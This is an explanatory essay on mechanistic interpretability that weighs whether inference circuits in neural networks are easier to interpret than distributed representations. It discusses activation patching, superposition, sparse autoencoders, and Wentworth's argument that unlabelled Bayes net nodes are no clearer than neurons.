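# Are circuits that carry out logical inference easier to interpret than distributed representations?

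## The claim, and the parts of a neural network it is about

An artificial neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a body of data, and reading them reveals very little about why the network behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain this behavior. Its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, uses the weights and activations (the numbers that neurons and layers output on a given input) to try to recover the procedure the network follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

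Networks that learn from ordinary text do at least two things that seem different in kind. They apply rules to facts in the input, as when a language model works out whether the conditions of a contract hold. They also draw on knowledge stored in their weights during training, such as the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. Many people expect the rule-following to be easier to understand. An online essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, describes and disputes a common perception that logic-based systems are very interpretable and neural networks are not. A narrower version of that perception compares parts of a single network instead of whole systems, and holds that the circuits that carry out logical inference are easier to interpret than the distributed representations that hold learned knowledge.

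### The argument

Written out, the narrower version has three premises.

1. Deductive inference consists of few, discrete steps.
2. A network that performs deductive inference gives those steps to identifiable components.
3. Networks spread rich learned meaning over many shared directions in their activations, and this meaning has no short description.

Therefore inference circuits are easier to interpret than distributed representations.

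Deductive inference means deriving a conclusion that must be true if the given facts and rules are true. In the standard example, called modus ponens, the rule "if it is raining, the street is wet" and the fact "it is raining" lead to the conclusion "the street is wet." Inferring rain from a wet street is not deduction, because a street-cleaning truck could have wet the street.

The first premise seems true for small problems. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of propositional logic in language models, uses a puzzle with two rules. C is true if A or B is true, and E is true if D is true. The model is told that A and D are true and B is false, and it must give the truth value of C. A person solves this by finding the rule about C, looking up A and B, and noticing that A alone is enough. Each step can be stated in half a sentence. Whether the steps are few depends on the problem, though, and a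 proof with a million steps is just as discrete as this one.

The second premise is an empirical assumption that could be wrong, since a network can give the right answer without having a separate place for each step. *A Implies B* allows from the start that a model may merge the steps or distribute them across all its parameters. Researchers are still testing the premise. For example, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) looks for the components behind individual reasoning steps.

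Premise 3 combines a claim about how a network stores a feature with a claim about what the feature represents, and either can be true without the other. A network might spread the feature "red" over a thousand neurons, and a single neuron might respond to something nobody can put into words.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each token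 that might come next.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads copy information from some token positions to others. A head does two separable jobs: it decides how much to take from each position, and it decides what to take. If x_j is the stream vector at position j, and A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the vector

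h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V · x_j

where the matrices W_V and W_O pick out what to copy and determine how to write it at the destination. The shares A_ij come from a comparison between a "query" vector at position i and a "key" vector at position j. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later comes round to the word "Aunt" again. A head can match the second "Aunt" to the first, attend to the word that followed it, and copy "Sally" forward as the likely next word.

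A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at one token position through a layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then adds a weighted mix of its neurons' outputs to the stream.

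*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that an attention head reads from the current position and all earlier ones, while an MLP layer reads only from the current one. Only attention heads move information between positions, so a model needs them to combine a rule in one sentence with the relevant fact in another.

Attention has also been easier to study than MLP layers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. Five years later Sawant and Krejčí still single out MLP layers as hard to read, because the network spreads concepts across the neurons. This gives some support to the third premise, at least as a description of where researchers get stuck.

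### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, but the term has been hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is any function of the input, but this would count an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as much as "cat". The second is any property that people understand, but this would exclude a chemical pattern that a protein-folding model represented before chemists knew about it. They loosely adopt the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

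A network usually represents a feature as a direction. A layer that outputs n numbers maps each input to a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed proportion among those n numbers. When two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

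A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how one such network, InceptionV1, detects a dog's head by combining detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car by combining detectors for wheels and windows. They also worked out from the weights what procedure its curve-detecting neurons follow. To test this, they set new weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

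Some of the circuits they found compute AND, OR or XOR (one or the other, but not both) over high-level visual features. This makes it harder to divide the network neatly into a part that does logic and a part that stores knowledge. Recognising a dog, for example, is a clear case of using learned knowledge, but it also involves logical operations.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers use three tools to connect such descriptions to a real network. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations to predict some property of the input, without changing the network. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, that layer carries the information, but the network may not use it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes another way a probe can mislead. In a hypothetical layer with a separate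 neuron for every pairing of colour and shape (red circle, red square, blue circle and so on), a probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the neurons for red things, even though the layer has no feature for red.

Ablation tests whether a model uses an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and sees which behaviour breaks. The test is imprecise because one activation may carry several kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location, and an ablation can damage any of this information.

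Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input to see whether the output depends on it. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. Whatever the two prompts share stays the same. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every component shows where in the network the difference between the prompts matters, though only for prompts of this kind.

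Researchers can patch activations from an altered prompt into the original run to see what breaks the answer, or patch activations from the original prompt into the altered run to see what restores it. Suppose component C acts as an AND gate, active only if both A and B are. Breaking either A or B breaks C, so the first method finds all three. Restoring A alone does not restore C, because B is still wrong, so the second method finds only C. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the pattern reverses for an OR gate. Real models contain OR-like arrangements, in which a backup attention head takes over when a researcher disables the usual one. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss much of an inference circuit, and the second premise would lead researchers to expect the small circuit that results.

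*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the questions researchers ask have progressed. They first asked whether a network encodes a property, which probes can settle. They then asked whether a component causes a behaviour, which requires patching, and later what algorithm links input to output. Premise 2 needs at least causal evidence.

### What a network computes and how it encodes it

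The argument compares a kind of computation, inference, with a kind of encoding, the distributed representation. In principle, a network can use either a local code, with one neuron per feature, or a distributed one, whether it is applying a rule or recalling something it has learned. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a representation as distributed when the feature's direction does not line up with any single neuron. The feature may involve two to five neurons, a tenth of the layer, or all of it.

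A rule is easiest to picture in a local code. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b" when a and b are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs with one such neuron per pair, each with a single clear meaning, but a thousand inputs would require 499,500 neurons.

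The same paper shows how to apply this rule in a distributed code. Each neuron is connected to a small random selection of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it becomes active whenever at least two of them are on. No neuron stands for a particular pair, but the average over all the neurons connected to both a and b is close to 1 when both are on and close to 0 otherwise, provided that few inputs are on at a time. The number of neurons needed grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights carries all the pairwise ANDs in a spread-out form. A probe for "a and b" could therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing, which is another reason to want causal evidence.

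Recalled knowledge can also have a local code. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dogs' heads at any angle. For language, Heimersheim and Nanda invent a toy circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both. The neuron works as an AND gate, but this is recall rather than deduction because "Nobel" and "Peace" don't entail "Prize". The model has to learn the association from text.

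The third premise describes knowledge in a distributed code. The word vectors for "king" and "queen" reflect what a model has learned about gender and royalty, but no single entry in the vector has to stand for either. Individual neurons in such a code can be baffling. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another, from the image classifier ResNet50, that is highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causing some interference between them.

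So even if inference is simple and distributed codes are hard to interpret, the conclusion follows only if networks also carry out inference mostly in codes that people can read and store learned knowledge mostly in codes that they cannot.

### One gate in two codes

A single AND gate shows the difference between the computation and the code. Suppose one neuron holds a, a second holds b, and a third computes ReLU(a + b − 1). This network is easy to read from its diagram. Now suppose we move the two inputs onto new directions, so that the first two neurons take the values (0.6, 0.8) when a is true, (−0.8, 0.6) when b is true, and the sum of these when both are true. The third neuron still computes the same function if its weights are (−0.2, 1.4), the sum of the two new directions, and its bias stays at −1.

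| a | b | First two neurons, local code | First two neurons, rotated code | Weighted sum minus 1, either code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |

The outputs are identical in every row. The logic is unchanged and just as short, but neither of the first two neurons represents a or b any more. The first is positive when a alone is true, strongly negative when b alone is true, and slightly negative when both are. A researcher who looked only at this neuron would struggle to guess that it belongs to an AND gate.

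The residual stream is a linear space, and Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect individual entries of the stream to be meaningful, and many authors use the word "neuron" only where there is such a reason, such as just after an activation function. The rotated code in the table belongs in the stream, since a ReLU neuron cannot output −0.8. If a ReLU cut the negative values to zero before the gate read them, the answer for two true inputs would fall from 1 to 0.96. Because activation functions can alter rotated codes in this way, training somewhat favours features that line up with neurons. The effect is weak enough that polysemantic neurons are still common, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consensus that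 interpreters should look for the underlying directions instead of treating the neuron as the unit of analysis.

Anyone who knows the directions can undo the rotation. Multiplying the rotated pair by (0.6, 0.8) entry by entry and adding the results gives exactly a, and doing the same with (−0.8, 0.6) gives b. Olah describes a code that is just a rotated local code as distributed only in a trivial sense. In a trained network, though, researchers don't know the directions in advance, and if there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

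## Following the steps and knowing what the symbols mean

The AND neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) is about as easy to read as any part of a network could be, but its formula doesn't show what a and b represent. They might be two conditions in a contract, or "the landmark is the Colosseum" and "the sentence states a location", or two properties that no human language has a word for. People may call a system interpretable because they can follow its steps or because they know what its symbols mean, and this neuron's formula only lets them follow the steps.

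### Traceability, grounding and simulatability

Traceability is how far a person can follow the steps a system takes from input to output. Grounding is the correspondence between an internal symbol or activation and the thing in the world it stands for. Ash Gray, a commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, made this distinction, calling the two "white-boxing" and "grounding", after noticing that two people in the discussion were talking about different things, one about traceability and the other about grounding.

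A decision tree can be easy to follow even when the meaning of its labels is unclear. It consists of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines which branch to follow. Suppose a bank's tree starts with "stable employment?" and then "high debt?". Anyone can trace an application through it, but inspecting the tree won't reveal whether the first question picks out people with stable employment or only people who ticked something on a form.

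A person can trace a neural network too, in a limited sense, since every multiplication in it can be inspected. But a large language model needs billions of multiplications to produce one word, and none of them alone is a reason for that word. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a stricter standard called simulatability, which a model meets if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only a few orders of magnitude.

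Lipton points out that a model can be too large to understand as a whole even when each of its predictions is easy to follow. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have 2²⁰ endpoints, a little over a million, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind, but a customer could check one refusal in a minute by answering twenty questions. For this reason, he argues that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable.

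Lipton also describes decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A tree node meaning "diastolic blood pressure over 150" would qualify. Decomposability is closer to grounding, but he warns that it is easy to overrate. For example, a linear model of flu risk multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on "vaccinated" can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so people who know what "vaccinated" means can still be misled by its weight.

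### Wentworth's argument from labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the essay that Gray was commenting on in 2022. His example comes from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causal reasoning. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Each of the five variables has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that directly affect it. Such a model is a Bayesian network, or Bayes net. With x₁ for season, x₂ for sprinkler, x₃ for rain, x₄ for wetness and x₅ for slipperiness, the probability of any complete state of affairs is

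P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁) · P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) · P(x₅ | x₄)

The network's reasoning can look thoughtful. Suppose that in a given season the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, it rains independently with probability 0.2, and the sidewalk is wet exactly when the sprinkler is on, it rains, or both. The probability that the sidewalk is wet is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Seeing that the sidewalk is wet raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. Then learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the probability of rain back to 0.2, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet sidewalk.

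That calculation does not depend on the network being about sprinklers. Wentworth points out that the same network could describe his sleep. In that version, the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects his productivity the next day. If x₂ means "the room was hot", x₃ means "he did not exercise" and x₄ means "he slept badly", the calculation still gives 0.44, 0.45 and 0.2.

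Wentworth argues that labels such as "sprinkler" and "rain" play no role in a Bayes net's mathematics or in the code that runs it, so replacing them with random strings leaves the model's content unchanged. Without the labels, a node's meaning is no more apparent than a neuron's. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internals to things outside it, for instance by finding a neuron that responds robustly and specifically to trees. Doing the same for a Bayes net would mean deleting the labels and trying to rederive what each node stands for. He sees no reason why this should be easier than it is for neurons, and concludes that logical and probabilistic models have no advantage in interpretability. He adds that one could even call it lucky that deep learning is winning, since nobody looks at an unlabelled neuron and assumes they already know what it means.

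Much of this goes back to the AI researcher Drew McDermott's 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to Paine's summary (2009), McDermott thought that hacker culture, combined with the need to explore weird ideas, had crippled the field's self-discipline. He criticized, among other things, what he called wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding, a passage quoted by both Mitchell and the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

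McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the record looks far less impressive. In *Truly Part of You*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky renames the link and both nodes, which gives G1071(G1072,G1073). The deleted names "don't grow back", he writes, and a reader can't tell whether the record is about happiness or hamburgers.

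McDermott's criticism is milder than Wentworth's in that he held a suggestive name against a programmer only "until proven innocent", so the programmer could still justify the name. Wentworth can accept this and reply that justifying the names is the whole difficulty, for a Bayes net as much as for a neural network.

### Five rules without their names

To show how much remains after the renaming, the second column of the table gives five invented rules for a parcel service, and the third gives the same rules with each name replaced by a random code.

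| Rule | Original | Renamed | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a parcel contains a battery, it is hazardous. | G41 → G07 | If a student owes fees, the account is on hold. |
| 2 | If it is hazardous and going abroad, it needs a permit. | G07 and G88 → G15 | If the account is on hold and the student is in the final year, the student needs clearance. |
| 3 | If it needs a permit, it does not go by air. | G15 → not G62 | A student who needs clearance does not graduate in June. |
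| 4 | If it is express, it goes by air. | G30 → G62 | A student on the honours list graduates in June. |
| 5 | If it weighs under 2 kg, it is express. | G93 → G30 | A student with an average above 90 is on the honours list. |

Someone who sees only the codes can still draw inferences from the rules. Given G41, G88 and G93, rule 1 yields G07, rule 2 yields G15, and rule 3 yields "not G62". But rule 5 yields G30, and rule 4 then yields G62, which is a contradiction. So if all five rules are true, G41, G88 and G93 can never hold together. The reader can also see that removing any one rule removes the contradiction. They can reason backwards too. If G62 and G88 hold, G15 must be false, so G07 must be false, and so must G41. In the original wording, this means that a parcel travelling abroad by air contains no battery.

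A reader who sees only the codes cannot work out which rule to repair. With the names restored, rule 5 looks suspicious because a light parcel is not necessarily an express one, but written as "G93 → G30" it looks no better or worse than its neighbours. The reader also cannot tell what the rules are about, since the last column fits the codes just as well.

Logicians would expect this split. If each symbol gets its own new name, the renamed rules entail the renamed conclusion exactly when the original rules entail the original conclusion. Truth also depends on an interpretation, which assigns the symbols to things in the world, and the codes don't include one. A reader can therefore still trace and even simulate the five rules after they have lost all their grounding.

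More rules of the same kind would narrow down the possible readings without identifying the subject. Connecting the symbols to something outside the program would help more. Suppose the program contains a line that sets G93 to true whenever the scale under the conveyor belt shows less than 2 kg. Anyone who finds that line can work out what G93 means without a label. If G62 opens the chute to the aeroplane, its meaning is not hard to guess either. G30 is harder because it is connected directly to neither the scale nor the chute, so a reader has to infer its meaning from its place between G93 and G62. Most neurons in a deep network are like G30, with no direct connection to the network's inputs or outputs.

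### Whether the labels are only decoration

Several replies to Wentworth start from connections like the one between G93 and the scale. The commenter DragonGod objected that engineers ground the symbols themselves, because they choose the boxes to represent particular concepts and can define how those concepts map to the system's inputs. Alex Khripin, who had trained a neural network to approximate a physical system, gave the example of a conventional program in which "season" might come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a landscaping schedule or a valve sensor, so that each label records what its variable is connected to. Deep learning encourages a system to break down the separation between such variables to gain accuracy. A learned model might overrule the valve sensor when other evidence suggests that the sensor has failed. This could make the model more reliable, but how it decides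 may be hard to discern.

Another commenter argued that the labels are part of the data, so deleting them does change the content. On this view, a model fitted to a table with columns headed "rain" and "sprinkler" represents a known process, which becomes unknown if the headings are removed.

Wentworth's first reply was that engineers' labels go wrong too. Variables in large human-written programs drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and he thinks many ordinary bugs are examples of this. DragonGod answered that human mistakes are easier to correct than an opaque labelling process. Wentworth had already conceded that, among systems of equal size, the problem is much worse in those that generate their own structure.

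His second reply was that a fair comparison requires models that can solve the same problems. Logical and probabilistic models can in principle solve any problem that deep learning can, if only because someone could build a deep learner inside the logical system. But they can't match deep learning if a person writes their whole structure by hand. They would have to learn much of it from data, and then nobody would have chosen what the nodes mean.

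This second reply is right about the systems people want to compare, but it changes the conclusion. Another commenter suggested that the important word in "deep learning" may be "learning". When people build a model by hand, they decide what its parts stand for, whether they are writing rules, Bayes nets or even neural networks with carefully chosen weights. In a learned Bayes net, the observed variables still have labels from the data's column headings, but the hidden variables between them do not. Wentworth's claim therefore holds much better for learned systems than for the small diagrams in textbooks. Steven Byrnes agreed with the substance of the claim but thought the essay's title was too strong, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one with 5,000.

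The engineers' advantage disappears when we compare two parts of a single trained network, because nobody wired up either the inference circuit or the distributed representations of learned knowledge. If the inference circuit is easier to interpret, it must be because people can trace it more easily or because something about training happens to make its symbols easier to identify.

### Whether an anonymous node is as bad as a neuron

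Wentworth argues that once the labels are removed, the nodes are in the same position as neurons. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs (from examples, for instance), disagreed in the discussion. He pointed to Osbert Bastani's work on approximating opaque models with decision trees, and to Deep3, a structured learned system that matched the best character-level language models of its day. He argued that being able to trace a decision back through a tree is already an advantage over a neural network.

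His first example was slightly wrong. Another reader pointed out that the tree approximated a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the researcher corrected himself by citing a later paper by Bastani that does something similar for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In both cases, the tree only approximates the original model. Following its branches explains the original only as far as the two agree, and they could agree on every output while working quite differently inside. The same reader doubted that a tree approximating GPT-3 would help much, since a person could trace any one decision and still be unable to predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher replied that the same criticism applies to any large piece of software.

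The advantage holds for decision trees but not for every structured model, because a model can have a clear diagram and still use an inference procedure that is hard to follow. The online post *trying to approximate statistical models as scoring tables* calls two of the efficient inference methods for Bayesian models opaque. Belief propagation passes numerical messages between neighbouring nodes, often in many rounds. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of random samples and counts how often each outcome occurs. According to the post, no known method is both transparent and efficient, and researchers still lack a good way to divide the influence of the evidence into separate arguments that a person could weigh one at a time. The sprinkler example is easy to follow because it has only five variables and the sums fit on one line.

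A second objection came from a researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents probabilistic models as programs. The researcher accepted that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but distinguished "naming interpretability" from "structural interpretability". In most applications this researcher knew of, designers choose the building blocks, and the learning procedure searches only combinations of them. The researcher's examples included a 2015 system by Lake and colleagues that learns small programs for generating handwritten characters, and a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that learns programs describing time series. A reader can analyse a program from the 2019 system to find out whether the series is likely to be periodic, follow a linear trend or change its behaviour at some point.

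Here the components keep their meaning without their names, because they have fixed mathematical definitions. If a learned program contains a periodic component, the series probably repeats itself, though a reader can't tell whether it measures tides, electricity demand or something else. A reader can learn less from the parcel rules, in which every symbol is arbitrary.

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) extends the idea to richer features. A language model writes short Python functions that each compute a feature of the input, and a training procedure then builds a decision tree over those features. The resulting predictors compete with neural networks on complex tasks. They also partly meet Wentworth's demand for a comparison between learned systems, since no engineer wrote the features by hand. McDermott's test still applies to each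 function. A function called "has_tumour" might compute only the average brightness of a scan. A reader who replaces the name with G0034 can find this out by reading the code, whereas finding out what feature a neuron computes takes experiments.

The probabilistic-programming researcher also mentioned work that uses language models to restore readable names in obfuscated code. Yudkowsky's remark that names don't grow back is therefore too strong for programs, which contain clues in their structure and in the standard functions they call. A recovered name is still a guess about what the code is for, and could be one more wishful mnemonic.

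The commenter also suggested that generative models, which produce observations as well as classifying them, are easier to ground. A researcher can change one hidden variable in a model that generates images and see which part of the picture changes. Wentworth replied that researchers can do this with neural networks too, although in transformers the right change usually involves a combination of activations rather than a single node. The commenter agreed that some neural networks are generative. This is therefore a good way to find out what a variable means, but it is not an advantage specific to logical or probabilistic models.

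### Whether interpretability is only about meaning

Wentworth's conclusion also depends on the premise that interpretability means connecting a model's internals to the world. He grants that a causal diagram is somewhat useful without its labels, but he doesn't count that use as interpretability.

Khripin disputed this with the example of a deliberately crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads its code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. He called the detector interpretable but unreliable, because for him interpretability is about finding out why a system might be wrong. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, at least as a tree detector, because its variable does not track trees. They agree on every fact. The detector's steps are easy to follow and its variable reliably tracks green pixels. Only the label "tree" is false, and discovering this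 required someone who could follow the steps.

A third commenter cared about how far the system's concepts were from their own, rather than from reality. A system could share a person's mistaken idea of a tree and be perfectly understandable to that person.

Others pointed to understanding that involves no grounding. A researcher could recognise that part of a system computes a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, and replace that part with a standard library function without knowing what the signal is. Researchers also tend to define interpretability more broadly than Wentworth does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie neural networks' capabilities. The premise is better read as a claim about which part of the work matters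 most.

Wentworth defended something like that claim in a later exchange about hybrid systems, in which a neural network supplies symbols to a logical program. He liked the general idea, but argued that a network trained to output the symbol "tree" may attach it to something else that happened to score well in training. If nobody knows what the symbols passing between the modules mean, he said, arranging the modules cleanly is of limited use. His opponent objected that much of interpretability research studies how an algorithm uses its concepts, which Wentworth partly accepted. The opponent also said that Wentworth seemed to be changing his definition of interpretability. If it simply means having well-grounded symbols, the opponent argued, then it is a tautology that well-grounded symbols require interpretability.

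Wentworth himself conceded the most to the other side, when he sharpened another reader's objection. That reader had argued that a system built on a big Bayes net produces its outputs in a constrained way, through an inference algorithm that combines many local constraints, while a neural network may do almost anything. Wentworth imagined researchers discovering that a neural network runs a known algorithm for Bayesian inference over some large Bayes net. He said this would be a huge amount of progress, even if they still couldn't interpret most of the Bayes net, and that people who build a system from a Bayes net have this knowledge from the start. He called this a decent argument and at least partially accepted it. His reservation was that a Bayes net without the inference algorithm has much the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits in which each part depends directly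 on only a few others.

The researchers in this story would know which activations hold probabilities and which hold messages between nodes. If the network made a mistake, they could check whether the algorithm had gone wrong or had worked correctly from a bad probability table. They could edit one table and work out which other beliefs should change. At first they would not know whether any of these beliefs concerned rain or sleep, but they would have a much better place to start than a mass of unexplained weights.

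A circuit for modus ponens in a language model would put researchers in a similar position. They might show that one attention head finds the rule, a second finds the matching fact, and a later component writes the conclusion. These findings would all concern traceability. To learn what the rule and the fact are about, researchers would still have to read the vectors that the heads carry. In a model trained on ordinary text, those vectors may well be distributed representations of learned knowledge, the kind of representation that the original claim contrasts with the circuit.

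## Distributed representations and why they are hard to read

When an attention head copies a rule or a fact from one position to another, the vector it copies usually carries many features at once. In the rotated AND gate, the two feature directions were at right angles, so anyone who knew them could read each feature exactly. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and reading one feature also picks up part of any other whose direction overlaps with it. Most of the argument for the third premise depends on this interference.

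### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with three features in a plane. Each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1, 120 degrees from the other two. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5. To read a feature, one multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, as with the rotated gate, and then applies a ReLU.

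| Features that are on | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, it is read exactly, because it makes the other two readings negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two features are on, each is read at half strength. When all three are on, they cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish the resulting activation from one with no features on.

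The code therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely on. Shi and colleagues show what a network gains from sharing with an even smaller example, in which two features share a single number. One feature pushes the number up, the other pushes it down, and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. Reading them fails only when both are on, which happens with probability p². If p is 0.01, the average total squared error for the two features is 2p², or 0.0002. A network that stored one feature perfectly and treated the other as always off would have an error of p, or 0.01, fifty times as much.

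A network can learn this trade-off through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely on, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Only a few directions fit in a plane without overlapping much, but language models' representations have thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the chance that they overlap by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). So at least about exp(dε²/4) directions fit in the space without any two overlapping by more than ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions, each within six degrees of a right angle to all the others.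 For d = 1,000 and the same ε, the formula guarantees only 12, fewer than the 1,000 directions that fit at exact right angles, so the exponential growth matters only in large spaces.

Small overlaps between features also add up. If k features are active at strength 1 in a space of d dimensions, together they distort the reading of another feature by roughly √(k/d). In 10,000 dimensions, twenty active features cause an error of about 0.04, which a slightly negative bias and a ReLU can remove. Five thousand would cause an error of about 0.7, nearly as large as a real signal.

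In the example with one shared number, a linear probe can rescale the number and add a constant, but it can't apply a ReLU, so even the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotated codes also produce polysemantic neurons, and that such neurons appear even in toy models with more dimensions than they need. People are also quick to see patterns in what activates a neuron. The survey cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the most strongly activating examples about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

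### Recovering features with a dictionary

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition is a noisy, compressed version of a much larger network that has a neuron for every feature. If so, researchers might be able to reconstruct the larger network's neurons from the smaller network's activations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It takes an activation x, computes a long list of numbers z, and uses them to rebuild the activation:

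z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and researchers call the matching entry of z a latent. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. After training, a person or a language model labels a latent from the texts that activate it. Early dictionaries for small transformers had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and results like these made the method popular.

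*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly connected to what the original model does. The sparsity penalty is based on a guess that the shortest description of an activation will use the model's own features, and several known failures come from cases where it is wrong.

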